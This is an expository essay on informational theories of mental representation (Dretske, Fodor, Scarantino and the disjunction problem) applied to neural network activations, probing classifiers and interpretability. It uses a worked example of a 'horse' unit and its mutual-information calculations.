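# Information-Carrying Theories of Representation Applied to Neural Network Activations

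## What it means to say that an activation represents something

According to informational theories of representation in the philosophy of mind, an internal state of a system represents something because it carries information about that thing, much as smoke carries information about fire. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed the best-known versions in the 1980s to explain how brain states come to be about the world. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now often reason similarly. When they can use the numbers inside a network to predict some property of the input, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, they conclude that the network represents that property. Whether this follows depends on what "represents" means, and people use the word in more than one way.

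### Activations, vehicles and contents

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number from the numbers it receives, using weights adjusted during training. An activation is the number a unit computes for a given input, or the vector of numbers a whole layer computes. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides the network into two parts at the layer of interest. The upstream part maps an input s to an activation vector h(s), and the downstream part maps h(s) to the output. In this simple arrangement, the input affects the downstream part only through h(s).

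Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle, and the content is that the streets run in a certain way. The content determines what would make the map correct or incorrect. In a network, the vehicle might be a single unit, a pattern of activations across a layer, or a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes up a more abstract suggestion by the philosopher Nicholas Shea that the vehicles are sets of points in the space of possible activations, in which case no individual unit has to be a vehicle.

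Interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work inside, has tended to blur vehicle and content because it uses the word "feature" for both. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that layers contain features, which places features inside the network, but they also used the word for what units respond to. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used "feature" for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes used it for directions in activation space.

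Distinguishing a representation's content from its vehicle yields two research questions. The first is what a vision model represents, such as whether it represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The second is where and how it does so, including which layer is involved and whether the vehicle is one unit or a direction across many. An experiment can make progress on the second question without addressing the first. Someone who finds a direction that separates dog pictures from other pictures has a candidate vehicle, but still has to show that its content is *dog*.

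### A loose use and a demanding use

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate activation, so whatever h(s) is, it counts as the network's representation of s at that layer. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as engineering vocabulary because it lets people describe and compare internal encodings without first settling a philosophical dispute. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, is more critical. He quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the term now covers any causal step between input and output, which Ramsey calls "an utterly vacuous outlook". The complaint is fair when someone presents "the network has representations" as a discovery, because in this loose sense every network with a hidden layer has them by definition.

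Philosophers of cognitive science use "representation" more narrowly, for a state whose content helps explain what the system does. Under Harding's counterfactual test, the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. In her hypothetical example of a failure, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has been further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Whether or not this is true, the suggestion only makes sense if some state inside BERT has the content *verb*, which is false of this word. The existence of an activation vector at a given layer doesn't explain the mistake, because BERT also has one for every sentence it judges correctly.

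Accounts of representation usually require that a representation be able to misrepresent, that is, to represent something as being so when it is not. Harding proposes this as one of three criteria; the other two are that the representation carries information about a property and that the network uses that information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also includes the requirement, and illustrates it with a network that almost implements the right procedure for comparing inputs. On a few inputs, an internal state that should register "different" registers "same", which helps explain why the network outputs the wrong label.

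Yetman does not include misrepresentation in his own list of conditions. He imagines a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so a false representation need not lead to failure. A true representation does not guarantee success either, since someone may read an accurate map upside down. Both points seem right, but they concern the link between error and failure. The map is still wrong about the side streets, and a theory of content has to allow for such errors.

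*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) suggests that the loose use of "representation" relies on the demanding one. On this view, researchers call activations "representations" because they presume that the activations encode something the network can exploit. If so, a paper can define the word loosely and then draw conclusions that require the demanding sense.

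### Information, usability and use

Much of the disagreement lies between these two extremes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, maps this disagreement and distinguishes three levels at which people work with the concept of representation.

Level 1 defines representation as information. Any internal state that depends statistically on some feature of the world represents that feature, provided the dependence is not spurious. By this definition, the hidden layers of a network represent its input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is, even if nothing reads the heart rate.

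Level 2, representations as usable, requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or to be in a format that some later stage could plausibly read. Information can meet one condition without the other. The signals leaving the retina contain relevant information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain needs several more stages of processing before a simple decoder could extract it. Conversely, a rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form even though texture has no bearing on where the cheese is. Texture would matter if the rat needed to climb out, so relevance depends on how one describes the task. Experiments at this level typically test whether a simple decoder can recover the property from the state.

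Level 3 is representations as used, which requires that a state causally affect what happens downstream. Baker and colleagues describe a task in which a subject watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the motion of some of the dots. When experimenters altered activity in one region of a monkey's visual cortex, the animal's judgements changed, and because of that effect, activity there counts as a Level 3 representation of motion direction. The equivalent experiment on a language model is an intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation and checks whether the output changes as one would expect from the activation's supposed content.

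Baker and colleagues write that the later levels are "not necessarily more correct", and they see good work at all three. Level 3 requires that a state actually be used, which excludes some states that researchers studying learning need to describe. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound, without knowing its meaning, has a stored state that barely affects their behaviour today but will matter a good deal once they learn the language.

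At a neuroscience conference in 2024, the same group asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was informal and the sample small, but the result fits a pattern in which researchers have use in mind and evidence only for information. Even though the levels are not ranked, a claim about use still needs evidence about use.

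### Measuring information in bits

The phrase "carries information about" has an exact meaning from the theory of communication that the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948. Only three quantities are needed here, and *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) explains them for readers outside engineering.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

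H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values and the logarithm to base 2 makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0, since there is nothing to be uncertain about.

Suppose a faulty lamp, Y, comes on after every head of the fair coin and after half of the tails. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about the coin that remains after seeing the lamp. The lamp stays off a quarter of the time, and then the coin must have landed tails, so no uncertainty remains. The lamp is on the other three quarters of the time. Heads then has a probability of two thirds, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average is 0.75 × 0.92, or about 0.69 bits.

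Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which seeing the lamp reduces uncertainty about the coin:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) ≈ 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits.

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are statistically independent and positive whenever there is any dependence between them. It is also symmetric, so the coin carries as much information about the lamp as the lamp does about the coin. For the lamp, H(Y) is about 0.81 bits and H(Y|X) is 0.5 bits, and the difference is again 0.31 bits. Representation is not symmetric, since a city does not represent the map that represents it.

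Mutual information depends on how many values each variable can take and how often it takes them, so Pohl and colleagues divide it by the feature's entropy to get the share of the feature's uncertainty that a state removes. For the lamp, the share is 31 per cent, because the mutual information is 0.31 bits and the coin's entropy is 1 bit. Positive mutual information is also easy to find. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, as well as about the streets.

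### Probes

Researchers can rarely calculate the mutual information between a layer and a property directly, since the layer may have thousands of units. Instead, they train a probe, a separate classifier that takes activations and predicts a target property Z, which the activations supposedly represent. In the method described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the researcher runs labelled inputs through a trained network and records h(s) and the correct label for each one, for example whether the picture shows a cat. The researcher trains the probe to predict the labels from one part of this data and scores it on a held-out part, so that memorising the training examples doesn't raise its score. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

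The simplest probe is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) applied to networks layer by layer. For each possible label, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If the probe predicts the property well on the test inputs, the property is linearly decodable from the layer. Other probes have hidden layers of their own and can detect more complicated patterns.

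Probing, which trains a classifier to predict a property from a network's activations, links experiments to informational theories of representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a probe is most naturally understood as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property. If the probe makes few errors, little uncertainty about the property remains once the activations are known. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) spells out the strong assumption behind much of this work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. This assumption is close to an informational theory of representation in which the classifier measures the information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that informational theories explain why probes are relevant to representation at all.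 But as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a successful probe alone shows only that the property is decodable, and whether the network depends on it is a separate question.

### A unit and a thousand images

A simple invented example makes these ideas easier to test. One unit in an image classifier counts as on if its activation exceeds some threshold, and off otherwise. A researcher shows the network 1,000 images: 100 of horses, 50 of cows at night and 850 of other things. The unit turns on for 90 of the horse images, 30 of the nighttime cow images and none of the rest.

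| Image shows | Unit on | Unit off | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A horse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| A cow at night | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Something else | 0 | 850 | 850 |
| All images | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Suppose the researcher proposes that the unit represents the presence of a horse. The vehicle is then the unit's being on, and the proposed content is *horse*. An informational theory has to support that proposal using only facts about what the unit's activation carries information about. To do so, it must answer two questions. The first is whether the state is wrong when the unit comes on for a cow at night, or instead correctly represents *horse or cow at night*. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The second is whether there is anything the state does not carry information about.

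## Dretske's first account: information as certainty

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske set the bar for carrying information as high as it can go: given the signal, the fact must be certain. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the definition in terms of conditional probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

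P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is whatever the signal is about, F is a property it might have, and k is what the receiver of the signal already knows about the possibilities. The second condition means that a signal cannot inform anyone of something that was already certain. A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is petrol left only if the probability that there is some, given the reading, is 1.

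For the horse unit, the signal is that the unit is on, and s is the image. If the proportions among the 1,000 images approximate the probabilities, P(horse | on) is 90/120, or 0.75, so the unit does not carry the information that the image shows a horse. It does carry the information that the image shows either a horse or a cow at night, because P(horse or cow at night | on) is 1, up from 0.15 without the signal. When the unit is off, it carries no information about which of the three kinds of image the network has received, because some images of each kind leave it off. It does not even carry the information that the image shows no horse, although almost 99 per cent of the images that leave it off show none.

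The 10 horses that the unit misses do not count against it, because Dretske's first account depends only on the probability of a horse given that the unit is on, not on the probability that the unit is on given a horse. A unit that came on for only one horse in 100 and for nothing else would still carry the information *horse* when it came on.

Whether a signal carries a piece of information can depend on what the receiver already knows. If someone knows that a photograph was taken in daylight, then for that person the unit's being on makes a horse certain, so it carries the information *horse* after all. This is awkward for Dretske, who wanted to explain knowledge in terms of information but here defines information partly in terms of knowledge. He replied that one can trace each piece of background knowledge to an earlier signal until no prior knowledge remains. Scarantino (2015) writes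 in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that he knows of nobody who has worked out the details. For a network, it is also hard to specify what the receiver, presumably the downstream layers, could be said to know.

Dretske's definition also differs from mutual information, which is an average over all the states a signal can be in. The mutual information between the horse unit and the presence of a horse is about 0.29 bits, or 62 per cent of the initial uncertainty about whether there is a horse. That is a substantial amount, but we cannot infer from it what the unit means when it is on. Dretske argues that we can average how much information signals carry, but that there is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

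A perfect record in a sample is also not enough, because the signal has to depend lawfully on the fact. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the temperature of the room it hangs in, but not about that of another room that happens to be just as warm. Suppose one photographer happened to take all the horse and night-cow pictures among the 1,000, and no others. The unit would then pick out that photographer's work without a mistake, but it would carry no information about who took the picture if the same horse, photographed by someone else, would also have turned it on.

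### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske insists on certainty partly because he accepts what he calls the Xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. He thinks information could not flow without this principle. It matters for networks because each layer receives everything second-hand from the layer before.

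The principle fails for any threshold below 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and each of ten links in a chain just meets it. If the links fail independently, and any failure means that the original fact does not hold, the probability of that fact given the final signal is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This is below the threshold, so the final signal does not carry the information that the fact holds, even though every link met the threshold. With a threshold of 1 this cannot happen, because 1 multiplied by itself is always 1.

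A lower threshold also causes trouble when two facts are combined. Suppose a signal makes it 0.95 probable that an animal is a horse and 0.95 probable that it is brown, and the two are independent. The probability that it is a brown horse is then about 0.90. With a threshold of 0.95, the signal would carry the information that the animal is a horse and the information that it is brown, but not the information that it is a brown horse.

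Dretske's remaining argument is about knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you do not know that the ball is red, so it seems wrong to say that you have the information that it is. He sees no way to set a threshold below certainty that isn't arbitrary and still ties information to knowledge. Someone who only wants to know what a unit represents doesn't need that tie. The other two arguments are harder to dismiss, although a critic could accept that information fades along a chain, as photocopies of photocopies do.

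The obvious objection is that almost nothing is certain given anything else. Scarantino calls this the Stringency Problem. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, thought the requirement was a mistake, but not one fatal to the general plan. Dretske's defence is that we always work out probabilities against a background of things we take as fixed, which he calls channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go slack, but we set the probability of that at 0 when we ask what voltage the needle indicates. If we counted every conceivable failure, no instrument would carry information, just as no refrigerator would be empty if we counted the air molecules in it.

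When asking what a unit in a neural network carries information about, we can ignore some possibilities, such as a hardware fault corrupting a weight. We can't ignore cows at night, because they reach the unit through the input. Scarantino has a similar case in which children ring a doorbell and run away. We may take the wiring for granted, but children do this often enough that a ring does not make it certain that there is a visitor.

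Even if night cows were rare, the unit would not carry the information *horse* if they were a relevant possibility. Dretske holds that you cannot know by sight that Jimmy has come home if it could have been his twin brother Johnny, even if Johnny hardly ever comes home at that hour. Only Johnny's being a relevant possibility matters, and Dretske admits that deciding what is relevant is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. A researcher could therefore make the unit carry the information *horse* by declaring night cows irrelevant, and the definition includes no rule for when that is legitimate.

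### From information to the content of a belief

Even a signal that passes the test carries too much information to have a single content. A signal that carries the information that a shape is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is a parallelogram and that it is not a circle. Dretske says that these pieces of information are nested in one another. Similarly, when the horse unit is on, it carries the information that the image shows an animal and that it does not show an empty street. A belief is more selective, since someone can believe that a shape is a square without thinking about parallelograms.

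Dretske distinguishes two ways of carrying information to explain how a state that carries many pieces of information can have just one content. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form, because it carries nothing more specific about the cup or the coffee. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, along with the amount of coffee and the shape of the cup. Perception is like the photograph, and recognising something means extracting one piece of information and discarding the rest. The content of the resulting state is, roughly, the most specific information it carries about the object.

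Dretske himself applies this to computers. A program that recognises the letter A has to treat the size, orientation and colour of each A as noise and produce the same internal state for all of them. A machine that passed along everything it received would not recognise anything. By this standard, a probe that can read *horse* off a whole layer is weak evidence of recognition, because the same activations may also encode the animal's colour, its pose and the background. A unit that activates for horses of every colour and pose is a better candidate for recognising them.

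Some nested information is harder to separate. All water contains oxygen atoms, so any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. Dretske explains why a child who learns to recognise water does not acquire the concept *contains oxygen* instead by arguing that the content depends on which properties of the signal cause the child's response. Testing the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water, can show which properties those are.

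Dretske's definition does not yet allow a state to be wrong, because nothing can carry the information that s is F unless s is F. He regards false information as no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Beliefs can be false, so he needed a way for a state to keep its content even when it does not carry the corresponding information.

### A learning period, followed by error

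Dretske's solution starts with maps. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, even if the map-maker made a mistake and there is none. It means this because map-makers gave blue ink in general the function of carrying that information. An individual patch can fail to carry that information and still have the same meaning.

Dretske thinks that learning gives brain states something like a job, although nobody assigns it. A teacher shows a child birds and things that are not birds, and corrects the child's answers until some internal structure responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. That structure now has the content *bird*. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry a different piece of information, and the child has a false belief. Such mistakes are possible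 because the structure's content depends on what it carries information about during learning and stays the same afterwards.

Training and deployment fit this proposal well. Suppose the 1,000 images come from deployment, and the training set contained no cows at night. By the end of training, the unit came on only for horses, so P(horse | on) was 1 in the training set. On Dretske's proposal, training gave the unit the content *horse*. When a cow at night turns the unit on in deployment, the unit represents the cow as a horse, so the 30 night cows in the table count as errors.

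Most people would want this verdict, but it assumes that the unit turned on only for horses during training. A unit in a real classifier will seldom track a category perfectly, even on its training data. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, note that the difficulties of the original definition seem to reappear within the learning period. If a few odd-looking dogs had turned the unit on in training, it would never have carried the information *horse*, and the proposal could not give it that content.

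### Fodor's objection

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, calls the proposal "ingenious but hopeless". Some of his objections matter less for networks than for people. He doubts there is a moment when a child stops learning a word and starts using it in earnest. A network has such a moment if its developers freeze the weights, but not if they keep training it on the inputs it receives in use. He also objects that the proposal cannot account for false innate beliefs, because innate beliefs are not learned. Training sets almost all of a typical network's weights, so little in the network corresponds to an innate belief.

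His main objection also applies to networks. The training data contained no cows at night, but by the end of training the unit already had the weights that make it respond to them in deployment, so a cow at night would have activated it then too. If we count what would have happened as well as what did, training linked the unit to *horse or cow at night*. That content is true of a cow at night, so the unit's response to one no longer counts as an error.

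Dretske's theory is about lawful dependence, which covers cases that never came up, so he cannot easily reply that only actual training images count. Fodor points out that Dretske relies on such cases elsewhere. Dretske imagines a planet with two different liquids that a person would respond to in the same way, and holds that someone who learned the word "water" from samples of only one would still have a concept that covers both. The test with rust and air also weakens this reply. If new samples can show that a child's concept is not *contains oxygen*, then new images can show that the unit's content is not *horse*.

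Fodor considers the reply, on Dretske's behalf, that the teacher would have corrected the response if a night cow had come up in training, but would never have corrected a response to a horse. He rejects this because it makes content depend on what the teacher intends to reward, and a theory of how thoughts get their content cannot assume that the teacher's thoughts already have it.

The reply seems stronger for a network in one respect, because no teacher has to be watching. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the score from a loss function, a formula that measures how far the output is from the correct label. But people still chose the labels, and if they had labelled the images only "animal" or "no animal", a response to a night cow would have needed no correction. The loss function also scores the network's output and not the unit. Later layers might have learned to combine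 the unit with another one that detects darkness, and so label night cows correctly while the unit went on responding to them. So even knowing what training would have corrected may not tell us what this unit represents.

Another reply is to consider only the unit's actual history. Artiga (2012) describes a proposal by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, inspired by Dretske's learning period. Concepts reliably vary with many things, so Prinz holds that a concept must also have been caused by what it represents. Horses helped to produce the unit but night cows did not, so night cows are not part of its content, whatever would have happened if the developers had included them.

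This deals with Fodor's imagined night cow, and for a network one can often check the training data. It works less well for properties that were present throughout training. Every horse in the training set also had a large body on four long legs. If that shape activates the unit, there is as much reason to say that the shape caused the unit to develop as to say that horses did. The unit might then represent *large four-legged shape*, which is true of a cow at night. Dretske later gave up the learning period in favour of a theory on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating, as Winning and Bechtel (2016) recount in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*.

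### Giving up certainty

A simpler way to allow for error is to lower the required probability. With a threshold of 0.7, the unit carries the information *horse*, and it is wrong on the 30 occasions when a cow turns it on. Sebastián and Artiga object in *Information and Metacognition* that any threshold would be arbitrary, and would probably exclude some real representations and admit some states that represent nothing. A lower threshold also doesn't rule out *horse or cow at night*, since its probability is still 1. Two other definitions avoid thresholds.

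The philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed one of them in 2006. As Scarantino describes their account, they keep the "what if" part of Dretske's theory but drop the requirement that a law support it. A signal carries the information that s is F if the signal would not have occurred had s not been F. A signal can therefore be unreliable in general and still be informative on a given occasion. Suppose the unit comes on for a horse in a sunny field. If the image would otherwise have shown an empty field, and the unit would have stayed off for that image, then on this occasion it carries the information *horse*. With a network, one can test this by editing the horse out of the picture.

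Whether the unit carries the information *horse* depends on what would have been there instead. If the alternative to a horse in a dark paddock is a cow in the same paddock, the unit might have come on anyway. The Xerox principle also fails, because these conditionals cannot always be chained. Suppose a later unit responds to the horse unit and to other things. The smallest change that would have kept the horse unit off might be a slight blur, which would have kept the later unit off too. Removing the horse might instead have left a grassy field that turns the later unit on by another route. The later unit then depends on the horse unit, and the horse unit on the horse, but the later unit does not depend on the horse. Error is also no easier to explain, because when a cow turns the unit on without a horse present, the unit does not carry the information *horse*.

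Scarantino goes further and gives up perfect correlation. On his account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs whenever it changes that state's probability, given some background data d. He measures the change in bits as

log₂ [P(s is F | r, d) / P(s is F | d)].

The result is positive when the signal makes s's being F more likely and negative when it makes it less likely. The full content of a signal then lists every possible state of the source, with both the change in its probability and the probability it ends up with. For the horse unit's being on, the list is short:

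| Image shows | Probability before | Probability given "on" | Change in bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A horse | 0.10 | 0.75 | +2.91 |
| A cow at night | 0.05 | 0.25 | +2.32 |
| Something else | 0.85 | 0 | Ruled out |

The second row shows why Scarantino reports both numbers. When the unit is active, a cow at night is five times as likely as before, but there still probably isn't one.

This definition fits how scientists talk about information much better than Dretske's does. A vervet monkey's alarm call carries information about eagles, and a frown carries information about anger, even though neither makes anything certain. But Scarantino gives up the link between information and knowledge, since a raised probability can still leave plenty of doubt. He also gives up the idea that information exists independently of any possible receiver, because the probabilities depend on the background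 data. He argues that once those data are fixed, the information a signal carries is objective.

The Xerox principle also fails, as the horse unit can illustrate. Suppose that all the horse pictures are in daylight, and that 400 of the 850 other pictures are dark. A cow at night is more likely when the unit is on, and a picture of a cow at night is certain to be dark. But only 30 of the 120 images that turn the unit on are dark, compared with 450 of the full 1,000, so the unit's being on lowers the probability of darkness from 0.45 to 0.25.

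Raising a probability also cannot settle what a state represents, because one state raises the probability of many things. In Artiga and Sebastián's example, activity in the light-sensitive cells of the eye makes it more likely that light is striking the retina, but also that the sun is out, that the person is awake and that the shops are open. If the activity represented all of these, its content would be hopelessly indefinite.

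Scarantino's definition doesn't account for error either. When a cow at night turns the unit on, the activation still raises the probability of a horse to 0.75 relative to the same background data. That probability is correct, because three quarters of the images that turn the unit on show horses. Scarantino offers his account as a starting point for theories of representation and leaves it to them to explain how a state can be false.

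## Why correlation alone leaves no room for error

Dretske's learning period and the looser definitions that followed it all run into what Fodor named the disjunction problem. He set it out in 1984 and came back to it in books of 1987 and 1990. The problem faces any theory on which covariation alone, the tendency of two things to occur together, decides what a state represents. Applied to the horse unit, the argument has five steps:

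1. A state represents whatever it covaries with best.
2. Horses turn the unit on, but so do some cows at night.
3. The unit therefore covaries better with *horse or cow at night* than with *horse* or with *cow at night*.
4. So the unit represents *horse or cow at night*.
5. That content is true whenever a cow at night turns the unit on, so the unit makes no mistake about the cow.

The same steps apply to any other trigger. If a rocking horse also turns the unit on, the content widens to include rocking horses, and the unit still makes no mistake. Fodor compares the first step to a principle of charity, because it means choosing whichever content the state matches best.

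The book chapter *Covariance II* argues that we can't rule out a cow at night as a cause for being too unreliable, because any cause becomes reliable when we describe the circumstances in enough detail. The same cow in exactly the same circumstances would trigger the state again. Some mistakes are also regular, as when a person takes every shrew for a mouse. The first argument is especially hard to resist for a trained network. With fixed weights, a deterministic network gives the same activation for the same image every time, so each of the 30 images of night cows that turned the unit on will always turn it on.

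The unit also stays off for 10 horses, but these stop counting as misses in much the same way. *Covariance II* points out that if some cats never trigger a supposed *cat* state, a covariation theory gives no reason to include those cats in the state's content. The unit's content then narrows from *horse* to *horse of the kind that turns the unit on*, which excludes the 10 horses.

Not every unexpected trigger is a mistake, though. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes someone think of a dog, and they have made no mistake even if there is no dog around. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, stress that by 1990 Fodor thought the disjunction problem concerned robustness as well as error. Robustness was his term for the fact that a thought keeps its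 meaning however varied its causes. If a picture of an empty saddle turns the horse unit on, that may be an association rather than an error. We cannot sort the unit's triggers into mistakes and associations until we know its content.

Philosophers have challenged different parts of the argument. Theories of normal conditions count only triggers that occur in suitable conditions, such as good light and a sensible distance. On theories of function, content depends on what evolution, learning or training made the state for, not on covariation alone. Fodor's later theory, asymmetric dependence, gives horses priority over night cows because the cows turn the unit on only thanks to its link with horses. Other philosophers use only statistics, but look for a measure on which *horse* scores higher than the disjunction. In 1984 Fodor was willing to accept that, in a certain sense, false belief is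 impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution has won general agreement, and critics often suspect that a proposed solution relies on the notion of meaning it is supposed to explain.

### Mutual information is higher for the wider content

Mutual information, a graded measure, favors *horse or night cow* over *horse*, even though the unit's link with horses is much stronger than its link with night cows.

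Before we know the unit's state, the probability of a horse is 0.10, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. When the unit is on, the probability is 0.75 and 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain. When it is off, only 10 images in 880 show a horse, and 0.09 bits remain. The unit is on for 12 per cent of the images, so

I(unit; horse) ≈ 0.47 − (0.12 × 0.81 + 0.88 × 0.09) ≈ 0.29 bits.

For *horse or cow at night*, the probability starts at 0.15 and the entropy at 0.61 bits. When the unit is on, no uncertainty remains, because all 120 of those images show one or the other. When it is off, 30 images in 880 do, which leaves about 0.215 bits. Then

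I(unit; horse or cow at night) ≈ 0.61 − (0.12 × 0 + 0.88 × 0.215) ≈ 0.42 bits.

The table adds two more candidates.

| Proposed content | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information with the unit (bits) | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cow at night | 0.29 | 0.05 | 18% |
| Horse | 0.47 | 0.29 | 62% |
| Horse or cow at night | 0.61 | 0.42 | 69% |
| Image that turns this unit on | 0.53 | 0.53 | 100% |

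Dividing by the entropy, as Pohl and colleagues do, does not change the order. The last row shows the result of searching for the highest number. The mutual information between the unit and any property cannot exceed the unit's entropy, 0.53 bits, and among yes-or-no properties, only one that matches the unit's response exactly reaches that limit. So a researcher who looks for the property that shares the most information with a unit is looking for one the unit is never wrong about.

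The wider content does not always share more information with the unit than *horse* does. Suppose only 5 of the 50 night cows turned the unit on. The unit would share about 0.36 bits with *horse* but only 0.31 with *horse or cow at night*, because the latter includes 45 cows that leave the unit off. If those were the only two candidates, the unit would represent *horse* and be wrong about the five cows. But suppose those five were the only night cows facing sideways. The unit would share 0.41 bits with *horse or sideways cow at night*, so it would represent that instead and no longer be wrong about them. Whether a unit can be wrong therefore depends on how finely we may describe its exceptions, and mutual information includes no rule about that.

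Some philosophers think the problem is less serious than Fodor made it look. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content is whatever it correlates with positively. The horse unit correlates positively with horses, so it could mean *horse* and be wrong when it responds to a cow at night. However, it also correlates positively with the broader category *horse or cow at night*, and if that were its content, the same activation would be true. Sober and colleagues identify circumstances in which natural selection would produce a belief with the narrower content, but the content then depends on selection as well as correlation.

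In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine 8 basic theories that use only probabilities and causal relations, along with 240 hybrids of them. Some of these theories can handle the disjunction problem, but none of those can also solve the distality problem of explaining why a state represents a horse, for example, and not something closer to the state on the causal path, such as the light the horse reflects.

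### Mixed units, altered images and background cues

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve on the forum LessWrong, applies the example of the horse and the night cow to interpretability research. John thinks most current methods look for correlations, such as a direction in activation space that is active if and only if horses are involved. If a network sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse, its real horse direction will fail that test. A researcher may then conclude that the direction has several meanings, when it has one meaning and the network is sometimes wrong. As a remedy, they discuss asking what training optimised the direction to respond to, which is a version of the reply from function.

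Correlations alone don't settle whether a mixed response is a mistake. Suppose a unit responds to horses, submarines and the legs of tarantulas, making it what interpretability researchers call polysemantic. It might have one disjunctive content, three separate contents, or the content *horse* and a great many errors. A researcher can use correlations to learn which images activate the unit, how strongly, and which other units are active at the same time, but these facts fit all three descriptions. Most people would reject the idea that the unit mistakes submarines for horses, yet find it natural that a unit mistakes cows at night for horses. They treat the two cases differently because cows at night look like horses to us, which is a fact about human vision and not about the network.

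One commenter on the dialogue doubts that individual components need tidy contents, since a network with enough mixed components can recognise objects perfectly. For example, suppose unit A responds to horses and submarines, B to horses and tarantulas, and C to submarines and tarantulas. A horse turns on A and B, a submarine A and C, and a tarantula B and C, so later layers can always distinguish the three. A researcher who labelled unit A *horse* would record an error for every submarine, even though the network as a whole classifies all three correctly.

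The measuring tool can also introduce error. Researchers often look for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Another commenter notes that if one of these directions responds to both cats and raccoons, there are two possible explanations. Either the network's cat detector also responds to both, or the autoencoder's training objective distorted the direction and the network's cat detector does not respond to raccoons. The correlation between the direction and the images is the same in both cases.

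Adversarial images, which someone has altered to make a network respond wrongly, often too slightly for a person to notice, raise a different difficulty. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of an empty street until it turns the horse unit on. The researcher then has evidence that the altered pixels turn the unit on as dependably as a horse does, but not that the network takes the street for a horse. The unit may represent *horse* and misrepresent the street, or it may correctly represent some pattern of pixels that ordinary horse pictures contain and that the attacker has reproduced. If the pattern and the horse always occur together in ordinary images, correlations over those images cannot show which of the two the unit represents.

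When altered images are added to the sample, the result depends on how many there are. Suppose a researcher adds 360 altered streets to the original 1,000 images, and all of them turn the unit on. The unit then shares about 0.08 bits of information with *horse* and 0.55 bits with *altered street*. If the unit represented whichever of these it shared more information with, it would now represent altered streets instead of horses, although nobody had changed the network. With only one altered street in the sample, the unit would still share far more information with *horse*. The researcher therefore needs a reason to choose one set of images over another, and that reason cannot come from the correlations because they depend on the choice.

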